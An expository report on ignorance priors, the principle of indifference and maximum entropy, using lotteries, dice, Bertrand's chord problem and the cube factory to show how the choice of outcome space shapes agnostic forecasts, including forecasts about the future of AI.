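# Ignorance Priors, Maximum Entropy and Agnostic Forecasts About the Future of AI

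## What is an agnostic forecast?

An agnostic forecast spreads probability widely over possible outcomes because the forecaster claims no specific theory of what will happen. People often make such forecasts about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), where there are no past cases to count and experts disagree. But the forecaster first needs a list of outcomes, and two people who know equally little can write very different lists.

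The simplest illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. The post retells a news story about a new national lottery in Australia. A reporter asked a man on the street whether he would play, and he said yes. The reporter then asked what he thought his odds of winning were. "Fifty-fifty," he said, "either I win or I don't."

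Almost everyone can tell that this is wrong, but identifying the mistaken step is harder and requires defining a few terms.

### Degrees of belief and the outcome space

Probability here means degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person believes something. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a degree of belief of 0.8 in rain. Probability also commonly means the share of times something happens in a long series of trials, but an event that happens only once has no such series.

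Degrees of belief must be consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. The degrees of belief in these possibilities cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The degree of belief in any broader statement is the sum over the possibilities in which it is true. One argument for these rules is that breaking them can lead someone to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident that it is false should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 and pay $100, so the buyer loses $5 either way.

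The outcome space is the list of mutually exclusive possibilities over which a forecaster spreads probability. A partition is one way of dividing those possibilities into separate outcomes. The man in the news story used a partition with two outcomes, "I win" and "I don't win". This partition is valid because exactly one of the two will happen. His mistake was giving the two outcomes equal probability.

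### The principle of indifference

The rule he followed is a respectable one that mathematicians had used since James Bernoulli under the name "Principle of Non-Sufficient Reason". The economist John Maynard Keynes found that name clumsy and called it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The principle assigns outcomes equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. If a partition has $n$ outcomes, each gets probability $1/n$, and a statement that is true in $k$ of them gets $k/n$. For a symmetrical six-sided die that nobody has tampered with, this gives 1/6 for each face and 3/6 for an even number.

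The principle can also be applied to the lottery's combinations of balls. In Yudkowsky's *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (2007), a player must match six balls drawn from seventy, which gives 131,115,985 possible combinations. A ticket covers one of them, so its chance of winning is 1 in 131,115,985. The man's outcome "I win" contains only that combination, and his outcome "I don't win" contains all the others. He and a forecaster who counts combinations know equally little about which balls will come out and follow the same rule, yet their answers differ by a factor of about 65 million.

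There is good reason to prefer the longer list here, because people know how lotteries work. A machine mixes balls of the same size and weight, and nothing about them favours one combination over another. The combinations therefore meet the principle's condition that there be no known reason to favour an outcome. The man's two outcomes don't meet it, because people have good reason to expect that he won't win.

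Keynes's own examples are harder because they involve no machine. Suppose nobody has seen a book's cover. The book is either red or not red, so with no evidence about its colour, "red" gets probability 1/2. By the same reasoning, "black" and "blue" also get 1/2 each. The book can be at most one of these colours, but the three probabilities add up to 1.5. Or suppose a man lives in some country, and the forecaster doesn't know the size or population of any country. The man is then as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France, so he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But a forecaster who starts with "the British Isles" and "France" as the two outcomes gives them even odds. Keynes thought it implausible that the number of names a forecaster knows for the parts of a region should count as evidence about where somebody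 lives.

The nineteenth-century economist and logician William Stanley Jevons reasoned much like the lottery man. He gave probability 1/2 to the statement "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", arguing that a person who doesn't know what the words mean could not reasonably give any other number. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have given 1/2 to the statement that a Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube. He concluded that the principle of indifference gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for equal probability. Two statements cannot be equally probable if there is any ground for telling them apart, but the absence of such a ground does not determine which statements to compare.

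The man on the street may not have been calculating anything. Researchers who ask people for probabilities sometimes find a spike of answers at exactly 50. In *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) traced the spike to people's everyday use of "fifty-fifty" to say that they don't know. On that reading, his answer was closer to "I don't know" than to a probability of 50%.

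Keynes used two urns to raise a serious question about how to represent ignorance. One holds five white balls and five black ones, and the other holds ten balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. The principle of indifference gives a probability of 1/2 for drawing white from either urn, although the forecaster knows much more about the first. Keynes thought the forecaster's beliefs ought to reflect this difference. Some of his successors allow the belief about the second urn to be an interval from 0 to 1, while others defend the single number. Bayesians also disagree on the related question of how binding the principle is. Subjective Bayesians hold that a forecaster *may* spread belief evenly over the faces of a die, and objective Bayesians hold that a forecaster with no other information *ought* to. An agnostic forecaster, as this report uses the term, agrees to give numbers and so has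 to choose an outcome space.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

A prior is the set of probabilities that someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The probabilities they hold afterward become the prior for the next piece of evidence. An ignorance prior is meant to express little or no knowledge of which outcome will occur. The oldest method for constructing one is the principle of indifference. The rule of maximum entropy extends that principle to cases of partial knowledge by selecting the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known.

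Bayes' rule governs how evidence should change a prior. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare two probabilities directly: odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance for every four against, or a probability of 1/5. For two competing hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a piece of evidence $E$, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

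Here $P(H_1 \mid E)$ means the probability of $H_1$ given $E$. The left side is the odds after the evidence, which equal the odds before it (the first fraction on the right) times the likelihood ratio (the second). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other.

Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) works through a medical case. In a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones, a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3:1. A positive test therefore raises a patient's odds of being sick from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 100 people, 18 of the 20 who are sick and 24 of the 80 who are healthy test positive, so 18 of the 42 people with positive tests are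 sick. The positive result roughly doubles the probability of sickness from 20%, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

Bayes' rule does not supply the starting odds, and the lottery shows how much the result can depend on them. In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky imagines a black box that always beeps when someone enters the winning combination, and beeps a quarter of the time for a losing one. A beep therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. If the man who started at fifty-fifty enters his ticket and hears a beep, his odds become 4 to 1 in favour of winning, or 80%. A forecaster who started from the combinations, with odds of 1 to 131,115,984, ends up with odds of 1 to 32,778,996.

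Suppose the ticket is tested in ten such boxes and all of them beep, each independently of the others. The man now puts the odds that he holds the winning ticket at more than a million to one. The forecaster who counted combinations still puts the odds at about 125 to 1 against, and would think a win more likely than a loss only after the fourteenth beep. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. They would agree if they had enough boxes, but there is usually little evidence for forecasts about things that have never happened before.

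### Agnostic forecasts and specific theories

A spectator who has never heard of any of the eight horses in a race has no reason to favour one. The spectator makes an agnostic forecast by giving each horse a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%, of winning.

A second spectator, a trainer, has noticed that it rained all night and believes that Horse 3 is the only runner that likes wet ground. The trainer gives Horse 3 a probability of 65% and each of the other seven horses 5%. This forecast expresses a specific theory, which is an account that concentrates probability on a few outcomes and so risks being clearly wrong. The trainer had to take the extra probability for Horse 3 from the other horses, since the total cannot exceed 100%.

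The result of the race is then evidence for one forecast over the other. The trainer gave Horse 3 a 65% chance and the agnostic spectator gave it 12.5%, so a win for Horse 3 favours the trainer by a likelihood ratio of 5.2 to 1. The trainer gave each of the other horses 5%, so a win for any of them favours the agnostic by 2.5 to 1. A bolder trainer who had put 93% on Horse 3 and 1% on each of the others would gain a little more if Horse 3 won (about 7.4 to 1) and lose a lot more if it didn't (12.5 to 1). Because the agnostic spectator gave every possible result the same 12.5%, no result can do much to discredit or support that forecast.

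Someone with no theory may still have information. Penn State's *Subjective Probability*, a lesson in an online statistics course, sets a problem with four horses and advises against assigning their chances by gut feeling when the amounts bet on each horse are available. The same advice applies to the agnostic spectator. Seeing the bets gives the spectator a reason to favour some horses over others, so equal chances no longer describe what the spectator knows.

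Agnostic forecasts can also sound confident. The spectator would say that Horse 3 will probably lose, with a probability of seven in eight. In a race with a thousand unknown horses, the spectator would say that Horse 3 will almost certainly lose, with a probability of 99.9%, despite knowing even less about which horse will win.

### Two ways to be ignorant about AI

Something similar happens when people forecast how very powerful AI will turn out. One person has no idea whether the outcome will be good or bad, and so gives each even odds. Another person, who also has no idea, considers all the ways a very powerful AI could rearrange the matter of the solar system and spreads belief evenly over them. Almost none of those arrangements contain human beings, so this person concludes that humans will almost certainly be gone.

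The person who counts arrangements defends such an extreme number by saying that it expresses ignorance over a long list of possibilities, not special knowledge. The person who gave even odds also defends 50% as an expression of ignorance. Yet they disagree about whether most of humanity's chances are already gone.

The dispute has the same form as the lottery story. "Good" and "bad" correspond to winning and not winning, and arrangements of matter correspond to combinations of balls. In the lottery, knowledge of the machine gave a reason to count combinations. The two people would have to agree on what, if anything, gives a similar reason to count one list of possibilities for AI rather than another. They might also settle on a third list, such as the goals that an AI could acquire in training.

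The person who counts arrangements is making what Yudkowsky calls an anti-prediction, a claim that sounds startling but only denies a narrow possibility that an ignorance prior already makes unlikely. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* gives the example "You won't win the lottery". The man on the street might hear this as a bold claim that needs proof, but it only denies that one combination among millions will be drawn.

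## How does maximum entropy turn ignorance into probabilities?

Forecasters often know something, such as an average, that equal probabilities would contradict. The American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes introduced the rule of maximum entropy for such cases in 1957. Under this rule, forecasters start with a given list of outcomes and choose the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what they know.

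### Entropy as average surprise

The mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, gave the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is

$$H = \sum_{i} p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i} = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The term $\log_2(1/p_i)$ measures how surprising outcome $i$ would be. An outcome with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, an outcome with probability 1/8 carries three bits, and a certain outcome carries none. Entropy is the average of these surprises, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. (Another base for the logarithm changes only the unit.)

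In the eight-horse race, the agnostic spectator's probabilities of 1/8 for each horse have an entropy of 3 bits. The trainer's probabilities, 65% for Horse 3 and 5% for each of the others, have an entropy of about 1.9 bits. Over $n$ outcomes, entropy reaches its maximum of $\log_2 n$ when all the probabilities are equal, and it is zero when one outcome is certain.

### The die with an average of 4.5

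The method has three steps: list the outcomes, write down the constraints that their probabilities must meet, and, of the distributions that meet them, choose the one with the highest entropy. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) required the constraints to be "testable", meaning that anyone can check whether a proposed distribution agrees with them. For example, "There is at least a 90% chance that the quantity exceeds 10" is testable. The news that a well-informed person was pleased to hear that the quantity might exceed 100 may well be relevant, but it isn't testable.

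Jaynes's best-known illustration is a six-sided die. Somebody has thrown it many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. What probability should each face have on the next throw? Very different distributions have an average of 4.5:

| Distribution (% for each face) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones and sixes | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0.88 |
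| Only fours and fives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Straight line | 2.4 | 8.1 | 13.8 | 19.5 | 25.2 | 31.0 | 2.30 |
| Maximum entropy | 5.4 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 24.0 | 34.7 | 2.33 |

The top two rows exclude faces that the report gives no reason to exclude. The bottom row gives the high faces just enough extra probability to reach the average, and no other distribution with that average has higher entropy.

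In that row, each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower face. The ratio is constant because the entropy is at its maximum. Suppose we move a small amount of probability from face 3, half to face 2 and half to face 4. The total and the average stay the same, so neither this move nor its reverse can raise the entropy. A little calculus shows that this requires $p_3^2 = p_2 \, p_4$, which means that the probability changes by the same factor from face 2 to face 3 as from face 3 to face 4. The same argument applies to every run of three neighbouring faces, so a single ratio holds for the whole die, and only a ratio of about 1.45 gives an average of 4.5.

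When the forecaster knows the average of some quantity $f$, the general solution is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda f(i)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the forecaster adjusts $\lambda$ until the average matches the reported one. For the die, $f(i) = i$ and $\lambda$ is about 0.37. If the reported average had been 3.5, $\lambda$ would be zero and every face would get 1/6, because equal probabilities already give that average. If two constraints contradict each other, no distribution satisfies both and the method gives no answer.

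### A waiting time with a known mean

The same reasoning works for a quantity with no upper limit. Suppose someone waiting for a bus knows only that the expected wait is 10 minutes. Divide the future into short, equal slots of time. The argument about neighbouring faces now applies to neighbouring slots, so each slot's probability is a fixed fraction of the one before. As the slots shrink, the result approaches the exponential distribution. For an expected wait of $\mu$, its density is

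$$p(t) = \frac{1}{\mu} e^{-t/\mu}$$

The chance of waiting longer than $t$ is $e^{-t/\mu}$. If the mean wait $\mu$ is 10 minutes, the chance of waiting more than 10 minutes is 37%, and the chance of waiting more than 30 minutes is 5%. The bus has an even chance of coming within 6.9 minutes.

Because the ratio is constant, the expected further wait after 10 minutes with no bus is still 10 minutes. That would be a poor forecast for a bus that runs every 20 minutes, but somebody who knows the timetable can add it as another constraint. Without a figure for the expected wait, the method fails. The forecaster can always raise the entropy by spreading the probability over a longer period, so there is no maximum.

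### The base measure

The bus calculation treated equal slots of time as equal starting points. Tenfold ranges of time would have led to a different curve, and which scale to use is a dispute of its own. Jaynes noted that Shannon's formula was derived for separate outcomes, and that simply replacing the sum with an integral gives an "entropy" that changes with the scale. The repair is to state what counts as even. The weighting that does this is the base measure, $m$, and entropy relative to it is

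$$H_m(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities. Shannon's formula is the special case in which every $m_i$ is 1. The general solution becomes $p_i = m_i \, e^{\lambda f(i)}/Z$, and the exponential distribution comes from a base measure that is constant over time.

If the forecaster scales $m$ so that it sums to 1, then $H_m(p) = -D(p \,\|\, m)$, where $D(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/m_i)$ is the relative entropy, which measures how far $p$ departs from $m$. Relative entropy is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Maximising entropy therefore means choosing the distribution closest to the base measure, in this sense, that satisfies the constraints.

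With no constraints, the closest distribution to the base measure $m$ is $m$ itself, so the method adds nothing to the forecaster's starting weights. Jaynes also concluded that, apart from a constant factor, $m$ is the prior that describes "complete ignorance", so the old problem of finding such a prior remains.

In the lottery example, if the man on the street gives "I win" and "I don't win" a weight of 1 each, maximum entropy returns fifty-fifty. If he gives them weights of 1 and 131,115,984, it returns the odds that come from counting combinations. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) treats changing the list of outcomes as equivalent to changing their weights. So a forecaster can't defend fifty-fifty by pointing out that it has the highest possible entropy, because that is true only relative to the weights the forecaster started with.

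### Counting the ways an outcome can arise

Why maximise this quantity rather than some other measure of spread? Jaynes's answer counts sequences. Ten coin tosses can produce five heads in 252 different orders but ten heads in only one. For $N$ throws of a die in which face $i$ comes up $n_i$ times, the number of possible orders is

$$W = \frac{N!}{n_1! \, n_2! \cdots n_6!}$$

As $N$ grows, $\frac{1}{N}\log W$ approaches the entropy of the observed frequencies. The frequencies with the highest entropy can therefore arise in the most ways, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of throws. In a thousand throws, tens of millions of times as many sequences have the maximum-entropy frequencies as have the straight-line ones, even though the two rows in the table look alike.

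This argument assumes that every sequence is equally likely before the forecaster applies the constraint, which is the principle of indifference again, applied to sequences instead of faces. It also assumes that the forecaster has included every constraint that operates on the die. If a hidden mechanism blocks threes, for example, the count of sequences is irrelevant.

Jaynes accepted the second condition and argued that the method is most useful when its predictions fail, since persistent failure reveals a missing constraint. His example was the calculations of the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, which around 1900 gave the wrong heat capacities for real substances. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which became part of quantum theory. This is a good defence of the method in a laboratory, where someone can repeat the experiment, but a weaker one for a forecast about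 an event that will happen once.

In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2006) makes a narrower case for the counting argument. If you draw very large samples from a uniform distribution and discard all those without a certain average, the frequencies in nearly every remaining sample will be close to the maximum-entropy ones. Shalizi sees maximum entropy as a shortcut for this particular calculation, not a general rule of reasoning. For example, if Jaynes's die is fair and a thousand throws happen to average 4.5, about 35% of *those* throws were probably sixes, but the chance of a six on the next throw is still 1/6.

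### Axioms for consistent reasoning

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson instead listed conditions that any sensible rule for choosing a distribution should meet, then set out to prove that only maximum entropy meets them. In outline, the rule should give a single answer, and relabelling the outcomes should make no difference. Handling some of the outcomes separately should give the same result as handling them all at once. Two unrelated systems, such as dice in separate rooms, should get the same probabilities whether the forecaster treats them one at a time or together. With no information, the outcomes should be equally probable.

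The proof has needed repairs. In *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy..."*, Johnson and Shore (1983) conceded that their original axioms did not yield the result for separate outcomes like the faces of a die. They added an axiom that information already consistent with a prior should leave the prior unchanged. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink (1995) argued that the uniqueness proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions.

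The trouble lies in the condition about unrelated systems. According to Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, the proof needs more than agreement between separate and joint treatment. It needs the joint probabilities to be products, so that learning the result of one die says nothing about the other. If the forecaster drops this stronger demand, a whole family of measures qualifies:

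$$\left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Maximising this with $q$ close to 1 gives Shannon's answer. For Jaynes's die, $q = 2$ gives the straight-line row of the table, where the chance of a one is 2.4% instead of Shannon's 5.4%.

Jaynes would have rejected the alternative because it can introduce correlations between systems when nobody has evidence of any. Ferro and colleagues reply that having no information about interactions doesn't show that there are none, and they recommend the wider family for strongly correlated systems in ecology and economics. I don't think the axioms can settle this dispute, since it is about which axiom to accept. The dispute affects only forecasts with constraints, because without constraints every member of the family gives equal probabilities to the listed outcomes.

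### Playing against the worst case

A third argument treats forecasting as a game. In *Why maximize entropy?*, Doyle (1982) imagines playing it against God. The forecaster hears the constraints and announces a distribution. God then picks the real distribution from those that meet the constraints, and a neutral party draws an outcome from it. The forecaster's penalty is the surprise of that outcome, $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave it.

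With the maximum-entropy forecast for Jaynes's die, the penalty is 4.20 bits for a one and falls by about 0.54 bits with each higher face, to 1.52 bits for a six. Because the steps are equal, the expected penalty depends only on the die's average, and is 2.33 bits for any die that averages 4.5. The straight-line forecast's expected penalty varies among such dice, and is 2.80 bits for one that shows only ones and sixes. A forecaster who allowed only fours and fives would face an infinite penalty if any other face came up.

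No forecast can guarantee an expected loss below 2.33 bits, because God could pick the maximum-entropy distribution, and even a forecaster who knew this would have an expected loss equal to its entropy. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) prove this result for a broad class of constraints. The main condition is that a mixture of any two permitted distributions must also be permitted. They take no position on whether people ought to maximise entropy, and they warn that planning for the worst case has its own problems.

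The result also depends on the penalty. If the penalty is squared error instead of surprise, the straight-line forecast becomes the safest one for the die. Even the choice of equal probabilities depends on how the forecaster weighs mistakes. Babic's *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* defines the risk-free degree of belief in a claim as the one that receives the same penalty whether the claim is true or false. It is 0.5 if the two kinds of error are penalized equally, but 0.42 under one unequal penalty in the paper.

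Grünwald concludes that a maximum-entropy distribution is better understood as a safe strategy for a particular game than as a guess at the truth. For the die, an average of 4.5 is compatible with any probability of a six from 0 to 70%. The maximum-entropy forecast of 35% limits the forecaster's expected logarithmic penalty, but someone who used it to price a bet on sixes could lose heavily.

### The conflict with Bayes' rule

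Critics have long argued that maximum entropy is incompatible with Bayesian updating. For example, a forecaster gives each face of a three-sided die, numbered 1 to 3, a probability of 1/3 and expects to learn the die's true average soon. If the average is 2, maximum entropy leaves the middle face at 1/3. Any other average lowers that probability, to about 27% if the average is 2.5. The probability can therefore fall but never rise, while Bayesian updating requires the possible rises and falls to balance out on average.

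But a Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the news, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. Here none of the possible later probabilities is above 1/3, and nearly all are below it. The forecaster's 1/3 is therefore consistent only if they are already certain that the average will be exactly 2, which is strange for someone who is supposed to be ignorant.

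One reply is that the two rules serve different purposes. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024) uses direct observations in the likelihood, as Bayes' rule requires, and information about expected values to restrict the prior. Jaynes also used maximum entropy to set a prior and Bayes' rule to update it. This avoids the clash as long as the constraint is part of the background information from the start. It doesn't help the forecaster with the three-faced die, who already had a prior before learning the average.

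### Where does the average come from?

The reply also assumes that the forecaster has an expected value. In practice people have data, and usually set the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, found Jaynes's justification for this step unsatisfactory and showed that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. Whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayes' rule also depends on how the data are turned into constraints.

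The usual step ignores how much data there is. A three followed by a six has an average of 4.5, so those two throws would give the same probabilities as twenty thousand throws with that average. A Bayesian would instead start with a prior over the ways the die might be loaded and update it gradually as throws come in. In *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, Frieden (1985) worked out Bayesian answers to Jaynes's problem and found that they differ radically from the maximum-entropy answer. But these answers need a prior over possible dice, so someone still has to choose starting weights, now for the dice instead of the faces.

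Defenders can be stricter about what counts as a constraint. Williamson and Landes (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, hold that beliefs should match the evidence about physical probabilities and otherwise stay as even as possible. Two throws are weak evidence about a die's physical probabilities, so on this view they would hardly justify fixing its average at exactly 4.5. Foley and Scharfenaker allow approximate constraints, which the prior must meet only within some tolerance.

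Maximum entropy doesn't supply an average wait for an event that has never happened. If a forecaster chooses one, maximum entropy gives the rest of the distribution, but the resulting probabilities depend largely on that choice. Under the exponential distribution, an expected wait of 20 years gives a 39% chance that the event happens within ten years, while an expected wait of 50 years gives 18%.

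## Over which outcomes should ignorance be spread?

With no constraints, maximum entropy only returns the base measure, so forecasters still have to decide which outcomes should get equal weight. In a lottery, the way the machine draws the balls is a good reason to give each combination equal weight. For a length, a volume or a waiting time, there is often no such mechanism to guide the choice, and several descriptions of the quantity can seem equally natural. Spreading probability evenly over one description then makes it uneven over another.

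### Bertrand's chord problem

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a puzzle about an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with all three corners on the circle. If someone draws a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

The principle of indifference gives at least three answers to this question. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) works through them. One answer comes from fixing one end of the chord, placing a corner of the triangle there, and spreading belief evenly over the chord's possible directions. These directions cover 180 degrees, and the chord is longer than the triangle's side if it runs inside the 60-degree corner, so the probability is 1/3.

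We could instead spread belief evenly over the chord's distance from the centre. The triangle's sides lie half a radius from the centre, and chords closer to the centre are longer, so the probability is 1/2. Or we could spread belief evenly over the position of the chord's midpoint within the circle. The chord is long enough if its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. That region covers a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

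Bertrand concluded that none of the answers was false, none was exact, and the question was badly posed. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) quoted ten authors on the puzzle, including Bertrand, and found that only the mathematician Émile Borel expressed a definite preference.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published a simpler puzzle in 1989. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* discusses a version in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. What is the chance that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm?

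Lengths up to 1 cm make up half of the possible range, so an even spread over length gives a probability of 1/2. A cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre and the largest possible cube has a volume of 8, so an even spread over volume gives 1/8. The two forecasters have the same information, since anyone who knows a cube's side can calculate its volume.

More generally, if belief is even over the side raised to the power $q$, the chance of a side of at most half the maximum is

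$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^q$$

Length corresponds to $q = 1$, the area of a face to $q = 2$, and volume to $q = 3$. By choosing $q$, a forecaster can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Most choices would look contrived, but length and volume both seem natural.

### An event due between 1 and 1,000 years from now

Waiting times raise the same difficulty. Suppose a forecaster knows only that an event will happen between 1 and 1,000 years from now. A uniform prior gives every year the same probability. A log-uniform prior gives the same probability to each tenfold range: 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years, and 100 to 1,000 years. If the event is finishing a fixed job at a constant but unknown speed, the forecaster might instead spread belief evenly over the speed.

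| Belief is even over | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years (uniform) | 0.9% | 9.9% | 500 years |
| Tenfold ranges (log-uniform) | 33% | 67% | 32 years |
| Speed of the work | 90% | 99% | 2 years |

The first ten years account for only 9 of the 999 possible years under the uniform prior, but for one of the three ranges under the log-uniform prior. In the bottom row, the job takes longer than ten years only if the speed is in roughly the lowest tenth of its range.

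The log-uniform prior has an advantage here. A job done at a tenth of the speed takes ten times as long, so a log-uniform prior over speed is also log-uniform over time. Likewise, a log-uniform prior over a cube's side length is also log-uniform over its volume, so we don't have to choose between length and volume.

But a log-uniform prior needs a smallest value above zero, and the cube puzzle doesn't provide one. If the smallest possible side is 1% of the largest, the chance that the side is at most half the maximum is 85%. If the smallest is 0.1% of the largest, the chance is 90%. The limits also affect the waiting-time forecast. Moving the earliest date from one year to a tenth of a year raises the log-uniform chance of arrival within ten years from 33% to 50%, while the uniform chance stays at about 1%. Moving the latest date from 1,000 to 10,000 years instead lowers the log-uniform chance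 to 25% and the uniform chance to about 0.1%.

### Why no rule can ignore the description

The problem also arises with finite lists of outcomes, as in Keynes's examples of the book and the countries, so it is not limited to continuous quantities, which have no separate outcomes to count. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that the outcomes on a finite list may not be the right ones for the principle.

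Irrelevant detail can also change the answer. Suppose a birdwatcher records ravens as black or not black, and spreads belief evenly over the proportion that are black. The chance that most ravens are black is then 1/2. If the birdwatcher instead records ravens as black, white or coloured, and spreads belief evenly over the possible mixtures of the three, the chance falls to 1/4. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses a raven example to show that the principle of indifference lets this extra information affect beliefs about black ravens when it shouldn't.

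In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, the computer scientists Halpern and Koller asked whether any rule could keep probabilities from depending on how the outcomes are described. In their example, nobody knows whether an object is colourful. Maximum entropy gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2 if it is the only property listed. If red, blue and green are listed instead, there are eight equally likely combinations, and seven include at least one colour, so the probability of "colourful" is 7/8.

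Halpern and Koller prove that the problem isn't limited to maximum entropy. If a rule gives the same answers under every legitimate redescription, then from information that contains no probabilities it can conclude essentially nothing beyond what logic already implies. At most, it can add that an open possibility has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

A simplified version of the argument works like Keynes's puzzle about the book. Suppose an object can have only one colour, and the rule gives "colourful" a probability $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. Changing the label should make no difference, so "red", "blue" and "green" also get $\alpha$ each. But together they make up "colourful", which would then have probability $3\alpha$ rather than $\alpha$.

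Halpern and Koller also prove that such a rule can't treat unrelated statements as independent by default. Forecasters usually want that default, so that learning a bird's colour doesn't change their estimate of whether it flies.

One response is to accept that the choice of description carries information about the world. Halpern and Koller accept this only in part. They imagine two agents with different sensors that have not yet observed anything. If the description alone determined their beliefs, the agents could hold different beliefs about the distance to a tree, and would have to swap those beliefs if they swapped sensors. Halpern and Koller therefore recommend rules that give the same answer under a limited class of reasonable redescriptions, which includes replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" but not replacing "red" with "sparrow".

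A forecaster can follow this advice for the cubes by choosing a prior over length and converting it into a prior over volume, so that the two descriptions always agree. But the forecaster could equally have started with volume, and needs a reason for the choice. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) points out that the standard mathematics of probability can't provide one, because it doesn't distinguish valid uses of indifference from invalid ones.

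### Symmetry of the problem

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel identifies two strategies for resolving the chord puzzle. One is to argue that Bertrand treated several different questions as one. The philosopher Louis Marinoff tried this, and Shackel argues against his attempt. The other, which Jaynes used, is to argue that the question has a single answer.

Jaynes held that our intuitions about which *events* are equally likely are unreliable. He instead applied indifference to *problems*, requiring that two people with the same knowledge give the same probabilities. Bertrand didn't say how large the circle is, where it is or which way the observer faces, so if his question has an answer, that answer can't depend on any of these things. Jaynes called this the method of transformation groups, because each unstated fact corresponds to a change that shouldn't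 affect the answer.

He imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses a larger one with the same centre. If the circle's size makes no difference, the chords of the small circle must be distributed like those of the large one, scaled down. The chance that a chord's midpoint lies within a fraction $x$ of the radius from the centre is then $x^q$ for some positive number $q$. The even spread over directions doesn't have this form, which rules out the answer of 1/3. The other two answers remain possible, with $q = 1$ for 1/2 and $q = 2$ for 1/4.

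Jaynes then moved the circle slightly to one side. The same straw can cross the circle in both positions, and observers of either position should agree on the probabilities. Only $q = 1$ allows this, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed straws onto a five-inch circle until 128 had crossed it, and the chord lengths fitted the prediction closely.

Drory replies that the calculation describes the tossing of straws and does not confirm an independent solution. Where a straw lands does not depend on where the circle is, and this gives the sideways movement a definite mathematical meaning. With other ways of choosing a chord, symmetry under rotation, scaling and sideways movement leads to different equations, and Drory shows that all three of Bertrand's answers can come from these symmetries.

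The cube factory is harder still for this method. If the size of the largest cube makes no difference, the chance of a side of at most a fraction $x$ of the maximum must again be $x^q$. Uniform distributions over length, face area and volume all meet this condition, so the answers 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 all remain possible. A sideways movement settled the value of $q$ for the straws, but the cube puzzle offers no comparable way to settle it.

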